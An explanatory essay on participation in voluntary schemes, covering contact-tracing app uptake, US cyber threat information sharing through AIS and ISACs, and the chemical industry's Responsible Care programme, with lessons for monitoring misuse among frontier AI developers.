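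The simulated city had few other measures against the virus. People over 70 continued to shelter at home, and 80% of those with symptoms isolated with their households whether or not they had the app. Nobody outside hospital took a test, so users reported their own symptoms. Everyone who received a warning isolated, and 2% of them gave up each day. Their households also had to isolate to control the fastest-growing epidemics. Under these assumptions, the app suppressed the epidemic if 80% of smartphone users, or 56% of the population, used it.

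The figure was therefore an estimate of how many users an app would need to replace most of the effect of a lockdown. The University of Oxford's *Digital contact tracing can slow or even stop coronavirus transmission* (2020), a press release about the simulations, gave it as "around half", "around 56%" and "approximately 60%" in different places. It also stated that lower uptake would still reduce cases and deaths, and estimated that the app would prevent one infection for every one or two users.

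Many readers repeated the 60% figure without the question it was meant to answer. *Learning From the Past to Improve the Future* (Naous, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) cites the Oxford release for a threshold of 60% that apps need "to be effective", and concludes that even Europe's most popular apps lacked critical mass. *Identifying Barriers to the Adoption of Digital Contact Tracing Apps in England* (Palmer, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) more accurately describes the figure as the uptake needed to control the pandemic with no other restrictions.

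An epidemic has a tipping point. It grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average, and shrinks if they infect fewer. If the average starts at R, measures must together prevent a share 1 − 1/R of infections to stop the growth. That share is 63% when R is 2.7, but 33% when distancing has already lowered R to 1.5. The uptake an app needs to stop the growth therefore depends on what else people are doing. In Elmokashfi and colleagues' model, it is 95% when R is 2.7 and 40% when R is 1.5.

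An app still prevents infections below the tipping point. *Modeling the effect of exposure notification and non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission* (Abueg, Hinch and colleagues, 2021), a study by researchers from Google and Oxford, simulated three counties in Washington state at five levels of uptake from 15% to 75% and found a benefit at every level.

| Uptake | Result in the model | Source |
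|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4–12% fewer infections | Abueg and colleagues |
| 40% | Epidemic shrinks if R starts at 1.5 | Elmokashfi and colleagues |
| 56% | Epidemic suppressed after lockdown, with over-70s sheltering | Hinch and colleagues |
| 75% | 56–81% fewer infections | Abueg and colleagues |
| 95% | Epidemic shrinks if R starts at 2.7 | Elmokashfi and colleagues |

In Hinch and colleagues' simulation, deaths fell roughly in a straight line as uptake rose. The first users added few covered contacts, because the number covered grew with the square of uptake, but at that stage a small drop in transmission had a relatively large effect on the size of the epidemic. These two effects roughly cancelled out. Whether the epidemic shrank, however, depended on uptake passing a threshold.

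The misreading may have done harm by discouraging people from installing the apps. Someone who believed that an app was useless below 60% uptake, and who expected 25% of people to install it, had no public-spirited reason to install it themselves. This is a guess, because the evaluations of the NHS app did not test whether the figure put people off. But Naous and colleagues list a survey of 1,963 Americans in which the perceived benefit to public health and other people's willingness to take part affected adoption more than worries about privacy and security did.

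### What the NHS app achieved

The NHS launched its app in England and Wales on 24 September 2020. In *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App*, Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues (2021) studied it up to the end of 2020, when about 16.5 million people, or 28% of the population, used it regularly. It sent about 1.7 million notifications. About 6% of the people who received one later reported a positive test, similar to the 6.9% among close contacts found by human tracers.

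The first of two estimates of the app's benefit came from a model that multiplied the number of notifications by four factors: the chance that the recipient was infected, the share of later transmission that isolation could still prevent, how well people isolated, and the number of further infections each case would have led to. The model estimated that the app prevented 284,000 cases, with a range of 108,000 to 450,000. Across local areas, each extra percentage point of uptake was associated with 0.8% fewer cases.

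The weakest input was how well people isolated. In one set of British surveys, only 11% of people in quarantine reported following the rules properly, while more recent surveys found that over 80% did. Wymant and colleagues assumed that quarantine prevented 61% of the transmission it could have prevented.

Their second method, which did not need this assumption, compared neighbouring local authorities that had had similar case rates before the launch. It adjusted for income, poverty and how rural each area was. Each extra percentage point of uptake was associated with 2.3% fewer cases, which implied that the app had prevented 594,000 cases (317,000 to 914,000). About 1.9 million cases occurred, so the app reduced the total by 13% according to the first method and 24% according to the second.

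The larger figure excludes any benefit from the first 15 percentage points of uptake, which Wymant and colleagues assumed was negligible. Because this was an assumption, their study is not evidence that an app needs 15% uptake to be useful. The study also does not show whether benefit rises in proportion to uptake or to its square, because half of all areas had uptake between 24% and 32%, and both relationships fitted the data about equally well over that narrow range.

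People who install a health app may also be more careful in other ways. Areas where many people later installed the app already had different case rates before it existed. Comparing only areas with similar earlier rates removed that link, but some hidden difference may remain, in which case the 2.3% estimate is too high. The model leaves out users who kept their distance from others to avoid a warning, so its 0.8% estimate may be too low. Wymant and colleagues thought the true figure most likely lay between the two.

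A change to the app's settings on 29 October 2020 was closer to an experiment. The NHS released a version that warned people after less risky contacts, and notifications per positive user rose 2.9-fold. The estimated effect of each percentage point of uptake rose from 0.33% to 0.93% in the model, and from 1.1% to 2.7% in the comparison of neighbours. The rise in the model is weak evidence, because the model multiplies by the number of notifications. The rise in the comparison is more convincing because that method does not use notifications at all.

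However, a national lockdown and a more infectious variant arrived in the same weeks, and the margins of error before and after the change overlap. In another of the study's analyses, which compared matched pairs of areas in England, the effect was larger before the change (5.1%) than after it (3.9%), again with wide margins. The settings change supports the view that the app prevented infections, but it does not show precisely how many.

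In *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023) extended the model to the app's whole first year. They estimated that the app prevented about 1 million cases (450,000 to 1.4 million), 44,000 hospital cases and 9,600 deaths. They could not repeat the comparison of neighbouring areas, because people travelled more between areas from spring 2021 and immunity varied by area.

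The Oxford epidemiologist Christophe Fraser was an author of the original simulations and of both evaluations, and several of his colleagues had also advised the government on the app. A separate US study, *Evaluation of the effectiveness of Washington State's digital COVID-19 exposure notification system*, estimates that the state's app prevented 64,000 cases in a year in which users reported 155,000, or about 0.41 for each reported case. Kendall and colleagues' figures give a similar ratio of 0.47. Both estimates come from models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two direct measurements would be.

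### Losses between installing and reporting

A person can install an app without contributing anything to it. *A Data-Driven Simulation of the Exposure Notification Cascade for Digital Contact Tracing* estimates how many people took each step in Zurich in September 2020:

| Step | People |
|---|---|
| Tested positive | 1,923 |
| Used the app | 537 |
| Entered the code that warns others | 324 |
| Contacts who received a warning | 1,374 |
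| Contacts who called the advice line | 722 |
| Callers who received advice to quarantine | 170 |

About 28% of those who tested positive had the app, but only 17% warned anyone.

The losses in England and Wales were similar. Naous and colleagues report 26.8 million users of the NHS app in September 2021, probably a count of downloads. Late that month, according to Kendall and colleagues, 14.6 million phones were active and 10.6 million had contact tracing switched on. Those 10.6 million were 22% of people old enough to use the app, down from a peak of 29% in late June. Of the users who recorded a positive test, an estimated 40% to 55% agreed to let the app warn their contacts.

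Even at the June peak, the app could record only about 8% of contacts between eligible people, and the need for consent cut this to 3–5%. Bluetooth errors and unreported tests reduced it further. The app could still prevent many cases because stopping an infection early in a wave also prevented the later infections it would have led to.

Wymant and colleagues estimated consent in late 2020 at 72%, well above the later estimate. Using that figure, they calculated that uptake 20 percentage points higher would have cut cases in November and December by a further 24% in the model and 42% in the statistical analysis. They assumed that asking for consent at registration instead of after a positive test would raise consent to 95%, which would have cut cases by about 7%. If true consent was nearer 50%, that change would have almost doubled the number of warnings and cut cases by considerably more.

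### What raised and lowered uptake

Installing an app takes little effort, but following its instruction to isolate can mean days at home without pay. Much of the benefit goes to other people, including those without the app, who are less likely to catch the virus when users isolate. Palmer and colleagues interviewed 12 professionals who had worked on England's pandemic response, and one described the difficulty as asking people to do something with "no immediate benefit or reward". The government's £500 payment for low-paid workers who had to isolate covered only one worker in eight.

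Uptake differed widely between countries. Kahnbach, Lehr and colleagues (2021), in *Quality and Adoption of COVID-19 Tracing Apps and Recommendations for Development*, found that downloads averaged 23% of the population across 21 European apps. Finland's share was highest, at 51%, followed by Ireland's at 45%, while Croatia's was 2%. The table below gives Naous and colleagues' figures over the following year for some of the countries they covered, also as shares of the whole population.

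| Country | September 2020 | September 2021 | Services beyond tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 42% | 90% | Venue check-in, free tokens |
| France | 3% | 47% | Venue check-in, Covid certificate |
| Germany | 21% | 39% | Venue check-in, Covid certificate, contact diary |
| Switzerland | 17% | 19% | Venue check-in |
| Australia | 28% | 28% | Information and statistics |

These figures are only roughly comparable, because some count downloads or registrations and others count active users. Kahnbach and colleagues, for instance, put Swiss downloads at 33%. But differences in counting can't explain increases as large as those within Singapore and France.

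France relaunched its app in October 2020 and later let people use it to carry proof of vaccination. Naous and colleagues credit the added features, including this certificate, with the app's success. Some of the rise came earlier. Kahnbach and colleagues, writing before the summer of 2021, already put French downloads at 17%. A certificate is useful to its holder even if nobody else has the app, so it raises v0, the value to a lone member in the tipping rule for joining a scheme.

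In England and Wales, a rule about venues had a similar effect. From spring 2021, people entering some public places had to leave their contact details, which they could easily do by scanning a code with the app. The number of active users rose from about 13.5 million to 18 million by early July. Health officials made relatively little use of the check-ins to trace anyone, according to *Combatting SARS-CoV-2 With Digital Contact Tracing and Notification*, but the rule still brought in users whose phones could then record contacts. At the peak, though, about a quarter of active users had contact tracing switched off.

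Singapore did the most to raise uptake. In July 2020, the government began giving small Bluetooth tokens to older people without smartphones, and it later offered them free to all citizens. Two surveys listed in *Systematic scoping review of the implementation, adoption, use, and effectiveness* found that 49% and 54% of respondents had adopted the scheme. Uptake became nearly universal only after the government made the scheme the sole way to complete compulsory check-ins at venues.

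This happened despite a public backlash, which *The Roles of Trust in Government and Sense of Community* describes. In early 2021, a minister had revealed that the police could use the tracing data in criminal investigations, contradicting his earlier assurance. The entry rules still got people to register and carry a device, but did much less to get them to upload its data. *Use of a digital contact tracing system in Singapore* found that close to 100% of residents had registered a device, but compliance with uploading the data was only moderate.

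Participation can also fall because a scheme is working. In June and July 2021, infections in England and Wales surged and the app told large numbers of people to isolate, which newspapers called the "pingdemic". The number of phones with tracing switched on fell from 13.9 million in late June to 10.6 million in late September. Kendall and colleagues think the notifications and bad press may have caused this, but they lack the data to confirm it. Under the square rule, the drop from 29% to 22% of eligible people reduced the share of contacts covered from about 8.4% to 4.8%, a loss of more than two-fifths.

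### What people said they would install

Before the launch, Wiertz, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Predicted Adoption Rates of Contact Tracing App Configurations*, asked 2,061 British adults to choose between possible versions of an app and used the answers to predict uptake of each. Predicted uptake was 77.6% for a version designed for the highest uptake regardless of privacy, and only about four points lower, at 73.5%, for the best version that protected privacy (City St George's, 2020). Cass Business School's *Maximising public adoption rates of the COVID-19 contact tracing app* reported just 51.1% for the version closest to what the government was then planning. According to the same release, an app could combine privacy with wide adoption only if the NHS ran it, not the government.

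Extra services and money also mattered in such experiments. The 73% version gave users priority for tests, according to Fortune (2020). In an experiment in Germany, Naous and colleagues found that people wanted strong privacy protection, but also that useful extra services could attract groups with different priorities. They cite studies in the United States and the Netherlands in which payment made people more willing to install an app.

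The predictions were far too high, as Wiertz and colleagues had warned, because they assumed that everyone knew about the app. In Ireland, 83% of people in one survey said they would definitely or probably install the app, and downloads reached 45%. In Belgium the figures were 49% and 19%. Choice experiments are a better guide to which features people prefer than to how many will join. Similarly, a company that expresses support for a monitoring scheme before seeing the contract may not join.

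### Phone users and companies

The NHS app had millions of users, so no single user could noticeably change the result by leaving. It also hid their identities, so officials could not find out who had ignored a warning or refused to send one. A monitoring scheme for frontier AI has only a few members, and its organisers know who they are, so they can ask a member why it has sent nothing.

Companies also differ far more in size than phone users do. Suppose that six developers have 40%, 30%, 15%, 5%, 5% and 5% of user accounts, and that the two largest agree to compare the accounts they ban. Together they hold 70% of the accounts, so the scheme covers 49% of pairs of accounts. Applying the square rule to the share of firms that joined, which is a third, would give only 11%. If the three smallest firms joined instead, the scheme would include half of the firms but only about 2% of pairs of accounts.

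Even that calculation assumes that people choose where to open accounts without considering which developers monitor them. A virus cannot avoid people who have an app, but attackers can choose the developer with the weakest monitoring, so a 5% gap in coverage may contain much more than 5% of the misuse.

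## Sharing cyber threat information: many receivers, few contributors

US companies and government agencies have exchanged warnings about computer attacks through organised schemes since 1999. Many of the members are rivals, and most schemes let a member read every warning without sending one. In the government's own scheme, a few members have supplied nearly all the information, and the supply collapsed when one of them left.

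### Indicators and the schemes that pass them on

A cyber threat indicator is a technical sign that an attack is imminent, is under way or may already have succeeded. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) gives examples such as a malicious website and a newly identified technique. If a bank finds hostile software on its computers sending data to an internet address, it can share the address with other banks, which can block it before they lose any data.

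Information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) pass on warnings about cyber threats within an industry. Members report what they have seen, and the centre's staff analyse the reports and circulate them. Financial firms founded one of the first, the FS-ISAC, in 1999, a year after a presidential directive encouraged industries to set them up.

In 2016 the government added a faster channel, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that links members' computers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, runs it. To join, an organisation signs an agreement, sets up a server and connects it to its security equipment. When a member uploads an indicator, software checks it for personal information, and an analyst reviews anything the software flags. The agency's server then sends the indicator to members, whose equipment can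 act on it without waiting for anyone to read it.

AIS has one collection of indicators for federal agencies, a public one for all members, and a third for outside organisations that sign a further agreement. Organisations can also receive AIS indicators through an ISAC or a commercial security product, according to the DHS inspector general's review *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022). The number of members therefore understates how many organisations AIS reaches.

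Nobody set a participation threshold for AIS, and the level it needs depends on the kind of attack. Suppose that a share p of firms report what they see, and that an attacker uses the same server against k firms picked at random. The chance that at least one victim reports it is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If 5% of firms report attacks, the chance that at least one target reports is 64% for an attack on 20 firms but only 14% for an attack on three. If 20% report, the chances rise to 99% and 49%. A scheme with few contributors can therefore catch mass campaigns, but it will miss most attacks aimed at a handful of targets. A security company that watches thousands of customers' networks would raise the chance of detection far more by contributing than an ordinary firm would.

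### Does sharing replace spending on security?

Economists began to model these schemes soon after the first ISACs opened. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) found that firms that share information spend less on their own security.

A simplified example with two firms shows why. Each firm wants 10 units of protection, because any more would cost more than the losses it prevented. Without sharing, each spends 10. If each firm shares what it learns, and the other gets a quarter as much protection from this as if it had spent the money itself, each needs to spend only 8, since 8 + 0.25 × 8 = 10. Both firms are as safe as before and spend a fifth less.

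However, firm A can do better still by receiving without sending. Firm B then gets nothing from A and goes back to spending 10. A quarter of that, 2.5, reaches A, which now spends only 7.5. B has the same incentive, and if neither firm shares, each spends 10 again. Gordon and colleagues concluded that without some added incentive to share, firms would free-ride and invest too little. In their full model, sharing can raise or lower the firms' level of security, but it always lets a firm reach its old level more cheaply.

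Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) were more hopeful in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*. In their model, firms compete on price, and better security attracts customers. Sharing information and spending on security then reinforce each other, so a firm that does more of either gives its rival a reason to do more as well. They also found that sharing is more valuable in more competitive industries and for larger firms.

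Which model fits better depends largely on what a warning does for the firm that receives it. A warning that identifies a hostile internet address saves the firm's analysts from having to find it, so it replaces some spending. But the warning is useless to a firm without equipment to block the address, and a firm with good equipment also notices more attacks and has more to report. Most schemes probably have both effects.

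Neither model accounts for the size of a scheme like AIS. When there are only two firms, each can notice that the other has stopped sharing and respond, but in a feed with a hundred members, one member stopping barely changes what the rest receive. AIS is technically a club good, since outsiders do not get the feed directly, but anyone who qualifies can join for free. The law behind it also creates no duty to share indicators or to act on those received, as the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community points out in its *Unclassified Joint Report on the Implementation of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2021).

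### How AIS came to depend on a few members

The figures below come from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The last column also includes defensive measures, such as a rule that blocks a hostile address.

| Year | Federal members | Other members | Indicators shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 |
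| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 |

Between 2020 and 2022, AIS membership fell from 304 to 135 and the number of indicators fell by 93%. The loss of members does not appear to explain the drop in indicators, because the two happened at different times. In 2021, AIS lost half its members, but the number of indicators fell by only 18%. In 2022, it lost another 15 members, and the number of indicators fell by 92%.

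One federal agency accounted for most of the drop in volume. It had supplied about 9 million indicators, and when it stopped, the federal collection shrank by 99%. The inspector general did not name the agency, which had unspecified security concerns about moving information from its own system to AIS, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*.

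The loss of members is harder to explain. The inspector general blamed it partly on CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping them. CISA stopped promoting AIS in May 2022 without giving a reason, and one major organisation learned of the service only through its own research. But membership had already halved by the end of 2021, so the pause in promotion cannot have caused most of the decline.

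Volume recovered in 2024, as it had collapsed, largely because of one participant. A cybersecurity platform joined in March and began passing on indicators from its customers. It added more than 4 million indicators to each of the public and federal collections, making up 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one. Without the platform, AIS would have shared fewer than 2.3 million indicators that year. If the platform sent the same indicators to both collections, the total of 10.3 million counts them twice.

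Economists can measure this kind of dependence by squaring each contributor's share, adding up the squares and dividing 1 by the result. A hundred equal contributors give 100. The public collection in 2024 gives at most 1.3, however the other members divided the remaining 11%. If a hundred equal contributors had supplied the same volume, the annual total would have been identical, but losing any one of them would have removed 1% of the feed instead of the 89% that came from a single member.

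The concentration is less severe than it looks in one respect, because the platform's indicators come from many customers and so probably cover more kinds of attack than a single firm would see. But the platform can withdraw them all with one decision, as the federal agency did. The indicators also provide little information about attacks on organisations that use other security products.

DHS OIG put the average cost of running AIS at $1 million a month, or about $114,000 a year for each of its 105 members. Taxpayers therefore cover most of the cost of receiving indicators, while a contributor still has to pay its own staff to find and prepare them. Making the service free helped AIS recruit receivers but did little to reward members for contributing.

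### Indicators without context

Members complained about quality even when volume was highest. In interviews for the DHS OIG review of 2019 and 2020, federal and private organisations reported that most indicators lacked the context needed to decide how to respond. An analyst who receives only an internet address can't tell what the attacker used it for or whether the attacker still controls it. If a legitimate business has since taken it over, blocking it may cut off customers.

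The inspector general attributed the problem to the system's limited functions, too few staff and outside factors. It had found the same difficulties in 2017 and 2018. They persisted even though the volume of sharing then rose by more than 160% in a year, according to CISA.

CISA could not validate that increase either, so the 93% fall is measured from a 2020 figure that the inspector general had been unable to confirm. The collapse was real, since the departure of one very large contributor accounts for it, but its exact size is uncertain.

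Members who spoke to DHS OIG for the 2025 review called the feed useful and effective. However, only 10 of the 135 members OIG approached gave feedback, and all ten were private organisations. Members who had stopped paying attention to AIS were probably less likely to reply.

The information technology industry's sharing centre, IT-ISAC, argues that the test of a sharing scheme should be whether the information helps other members reduce their risk, not how many indicators are shared. Risk reduction is much harder to measure, because a member would have to record which warnings it acted on and what happened next, and in many cases the only result is an attack that never took place. A large count of indicators is easier to report to Congress, and a single automated supplier can produce one.

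### Fees, anonymity and quotas

Unlike AIS, the FS-ISAC admits only financial firms and charges them annual fees that rise with their size. Members can report an incident without revealing their name to other members, and colour-coded labels show how far readers may pass a report on. Members have no general duty to contribute.

The fees solve one of AIS's problems, because even a bank that only reads the shared information helps pay for the analysts who add context, so the centre does not depend on a government budget. A small bank may also be more useful as a paying member than as a contributor, since it sees few attacks that larger banks have not already seen.

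A bank that admits a break-in may lose customers or face lawsuits, and anonymity removes much of that risk. But if members do not know who sent a report, they cannot tell which of them never send any, and so cannot put pressure on free-riders. AIS offers similar protection, since CISA needs an outside organisation's consent before identifying it to other federal bodies.

The Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies, requires members to contribute a minimum amount of threat information to stay in, and gives more credit for indicators with useful context. The minimum directly addresses free-riding, and the extra credit gives members less reason to fill their quota with low-quality information.

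A quota suits security companies, which collect indicators every day, but it would suit a hospital or a small bank poorly. Such an organisation might see one serious attack in three years, and its report could be the only warning that others get. A scheme that expelled it for silence in the other years would lose that report. Organisers can avoid this by asking members to report certain events whenever they occur, instead of a fixed amount per week. It is then hard to tell whether a quiet member has had nothing to report.

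### The 2015 Act as a test of legal protection

Companies had argued for years that legal risk kept them from sharing threat information. Congress responded with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shares the abbreviation CISA with the federal cybersecurity agency. The act is a safe harbour in the sense used for the tipping rule, because it reduces the legal risk of taking part without raising the reward.

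The Act protects companies from antitrust claims and lawsuits over sharing threat indicators or defensive measures with each other or the government for cybersecurity purposes. It exempts the shared information from federal and state public-records laws and preserves any legal privilege or trade-secret protection. Regulators may not use the information to take action against a company's lawful activities. In return, companies must remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat.

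Supporters credit the Act with a large increase in sharing. According to IT-ISAC, it removed real or perceived risks that had kept many companies from taking part. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, noted in 2025 that organisations outside the federal government previously had no readily available way to share threat information. But the department had already begun work on AIS under earlier powers, and AIS opened within months of the Act, so companies got a new tool and new legal protection at almost the same time. It is therefore unclear how much of the growth from 2016 to 2020 came from legal protection.

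The Act's protections stayed the same from 2020 to 2024, but AIS lost about two-thirds of its members, and the volume of information shared through it fell by 93% and then rose almost thirteenfold. Legal protection may have been necessary for many companies to join, but it was not enough to make them stay or contribute.

Congress then let the Act lapse twice, which provided something closer to an experiment. The Act expired on 30 September 2025, and a temporary extension revived it on 12 November. It lapsed again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains that the law ending the second lapse renewed the Act to 30 September 2026 and applied retroactively to the original expiry date. A stopgap funding bill then extended the Act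 to 11 December 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

The political dispute over renewing the Act is mainly about online speech, not threat indicators. Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate's Homeland Security committee, will support a long renewal only if it includes an amendment to stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has sponsored two bills to extend the Act through fiscal year 2035. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Peters accused Paul of confusing the Act with the agency that shares its acronym. Paul objects to the agency's past work on online misinformation.

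On 1 November 2026, 35 business groups asked Congress to include a ten-year extension of the information-sharing law in the annual defence bill. The House version contains one and the Senate version does not, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). Senior officials in the Trump administration also want a plain extension. The law's protections are at risk despite support in both parties, because a single committee chairman can hold them back to win something else.

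### Did sharing fall when the protections lapsed?

Many people expected the lapses to do serious damage. The Congressional Research Service warned that companies might become less willing to share, and that exchanges between private firms and the market for cybersecurity services might even collapse without the Act's explicit permissions. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) advised companies to review their sharing relationships immediately and decide whether they could continue. In-house professionals told Bloomberg Government (*Shutdown Exposes Companies to Heightened Cybersecurity Risks*) that losing the protections was the most tangible effect of that autumn's government shutdown on private firms.

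Reports conflict on what happened next. An opinion article in CyberScoop, written during the first lapse, reported that indicators shared through formal channels had fallen by more than 70%, citing preliminary data from industry sharing groups and federal partners. A year later, Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension.

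Both could be right, because they concern different periods and channels. The 70% figure covers a few weeks with no protections. Daniel was looking back over a year in which the Act was in force most of the time. His members also have to share to remain members, so they are among the companies least likely to stop.

The 70% figure is weak evidence about legal protection even if it is accurate. AIS had already lost more than 90% of its volume in one year while the Act was in force, mostly because of one contributor. A 70% fall might mean that hundreds of companies shared less on their lawyers' advice, or that one or two large suppliers switched off a feed. Distinguishing between these would require weekly counts of contributing organisations before, during and after the lapse.

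The timing of the two lapses further weakens the test. The first began with the government shutdown and ended with the law that reopened the government, so agencies had fewer resources to receive and send information during those six weeks. The second lasted only a few days, hardly long enough for a company to change its practice.

Companies may also have guessed that Congress would restore the protections retroactively, as it eventually did. One of Peters's bills had proposed this during the first lapse. A firm that expected retroactive protection would have risked little by continuing to share. The mild effect Daniel describes therefore does not mean that permanent expiry would be harmless.

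Daniel did think the Act's uncertain status might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from expanding what they did. A company that already has a server, contracts and trained staff loses little by continuing through a short gap, but one that has yet to pay for them needs to believe the protections will last for years. If he is right, repeated short extensions would do most of their damage slowly, by keeping down the number of new contributors, and a comparison of volumes before and during a lapse would not show it.

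The Act's definitions are also ageing. Daniel believes they could cover much of what companies need to share about attacks on AI, but he would like Congress to name newer threats, such as distillation. According to Bureaucracy Times, GAO relayed experts' concern in November 2026 that uncertainty about liability is a main reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools.

### From voluntary sharing to compulsory reports

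Congress had already decided that voluntary reporting was not enough for serious incidents. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders reached government agencies and companies through widely used software. In 2021, an attack on Colonial Pipeline interrupted fuel supplies in the eastern United States. Concern about such attacks led to the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), as SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) reports.

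Under CIRCIA, organisations that run critical infrastructure will have to report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. If CISA thinks an organisation has failed to report, it can ask for the information, then issue a subpoena, and finally refer the case for a civil lawsuit. The agency estimated in its 2024 proposal that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, while AIS had 87 members outside the federal government that year.

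None of these duties has taken effect. CISA published its proposed rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 legal deadline for the final version. It sent that version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), and Bureaucracy Times described it as still there on 23 November. For now, reporting incidents to CISA is voluntary for everyone except federal civilian agencies.

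The delay reflects a disagreement about how much reporting to require. Many commenters on the proposal asked for a narrower scope, less work and a closer match with other federal reporting rules. But a narrower rule would reduce the coverage that the mandate was meant to provide. More than four years after Congress passed the law, the government still relies on voluntary reports from industry.

Even a finished rule would serve a different purpose from AIS. The Congressional Research Service describes sharing under the 2015 Act as continual and in every direction, whereas CIRCIA reports are occasional and go only to the government. A company that blocks an attack before it does substantial damage may not have to report it, although the attacker's address would be useful to others. A report that arrives after 72 hours may come too late for the next victim of a fast attack. Compulsory reports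 could still help CISA find out how much the voluntary schemes miss, since it could check whether anyone had shared a warning before each reported attack.

Congress could also make sharing indicators compulsory. The Congressional Research Service mentions cybersecurity firms and cloud providers as possible targets because they collect threat information from many customers. The AIS figures suggest that a rule covering a few dozen of these companies would produce far more indicators than one covering thousands of ordinary businesses. It would also stop large suppliers from leaving at will. But suppliers could comply by sending addresses in bulk without context, which AIS members were already complaining about in 2020.

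## Chemicals, nuclear power and aviation: self-policing with and without sanctions

In the 1990s, an American chemical company could belong to its industry's safety programme for years without reducing its pollution. A nuclear operator that ignored its peers faced higher insurance premiums and a regulator that could close its plant. In aviation, pilots and controllers report their own mistakes in exchange for protection from penalties. All three schemes began after serious accidents.

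### The chemical industry's code of conduct

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Other chemical companies' share prices also fell, according to *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003). Between 1980 and 1990, the proportion of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In the industry's own polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another.

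The main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Members adopted six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes required a company to keep reducing waste but did not state by how much. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the result to the association, which had never expelled a member for falling short.

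About 130 of the roughly 1,500 chemical firms in King and Lenox's data took part in 1990, and 160 did by 1996. Only about 10% of firms therefore took part, but they owned a third of the plants, and the association's members produced most of the industry's output. Small firms had little reason to join. As Jennifer Nash observes in a study of trade associations' environmental codes, a company can get many of the benefits of an association's lobbying without being a member.

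### Who joined, and whether they improved

King and Lenox asked whether members cut their pollution faster than non-members. They followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996 using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which larger plants must report their emissions. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of the most toxic substances counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and classed plants that emitted more than predicted as poor performers.

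Large companies with well-known names joined more often, as you would expect, since they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But companies that polluted more than others in the same branch of the industry also joined more often, as did companies in the dirtier branches.

Economists call this adverse selection, when a scheme appeals most to the members likely to hurt its reputation most. Suppose a membership badge is worth 5 to a dirty company, which expects lawsuits and protests, and 2 to a clean one. If joining costs 3 in fees and paperwork, only the dirty company joins. Now suppose inspectors make every member meet a standard, which costs the dirty company a further 5. The dirty company stays out, and the badge becomes a believable sign of good practice. If this raises the badge's value to the clean company from 2 to 4, the clean company joins.

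In King and Lenox's main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for permanent differences between firms, but this second analysis relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it might have missed a real effect in either direction.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn campaigners' and customers' attention to companies outside it. They also offer a more innocent explanation for the members' slow progress, which is that members may have reported their emissions more carefully in 1990. They would then have looked dirtier than they were and had less left to cut.

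In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to separate the effect of joining from the kind of company that joins, using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, uses Dow Chemical as an example. Political pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade the company to join, which would enrol its Louisiana plant too. Nothing else has changed in Louisiana, so if pollution there rises or falls relative to similar plants, membership is the likely cause.

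By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase equalled about four years of average reductions. The method assumes that a cleaner process developed in New Jersey does not spread to Louisiana. If it did spread, the programme would look better than it was, so such spread cannot explain the estimated increase. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The earlier draft, with fewer plants, found a rise of only 7–9% in toxic air pollution per employee, and only in some versions of the analysis.

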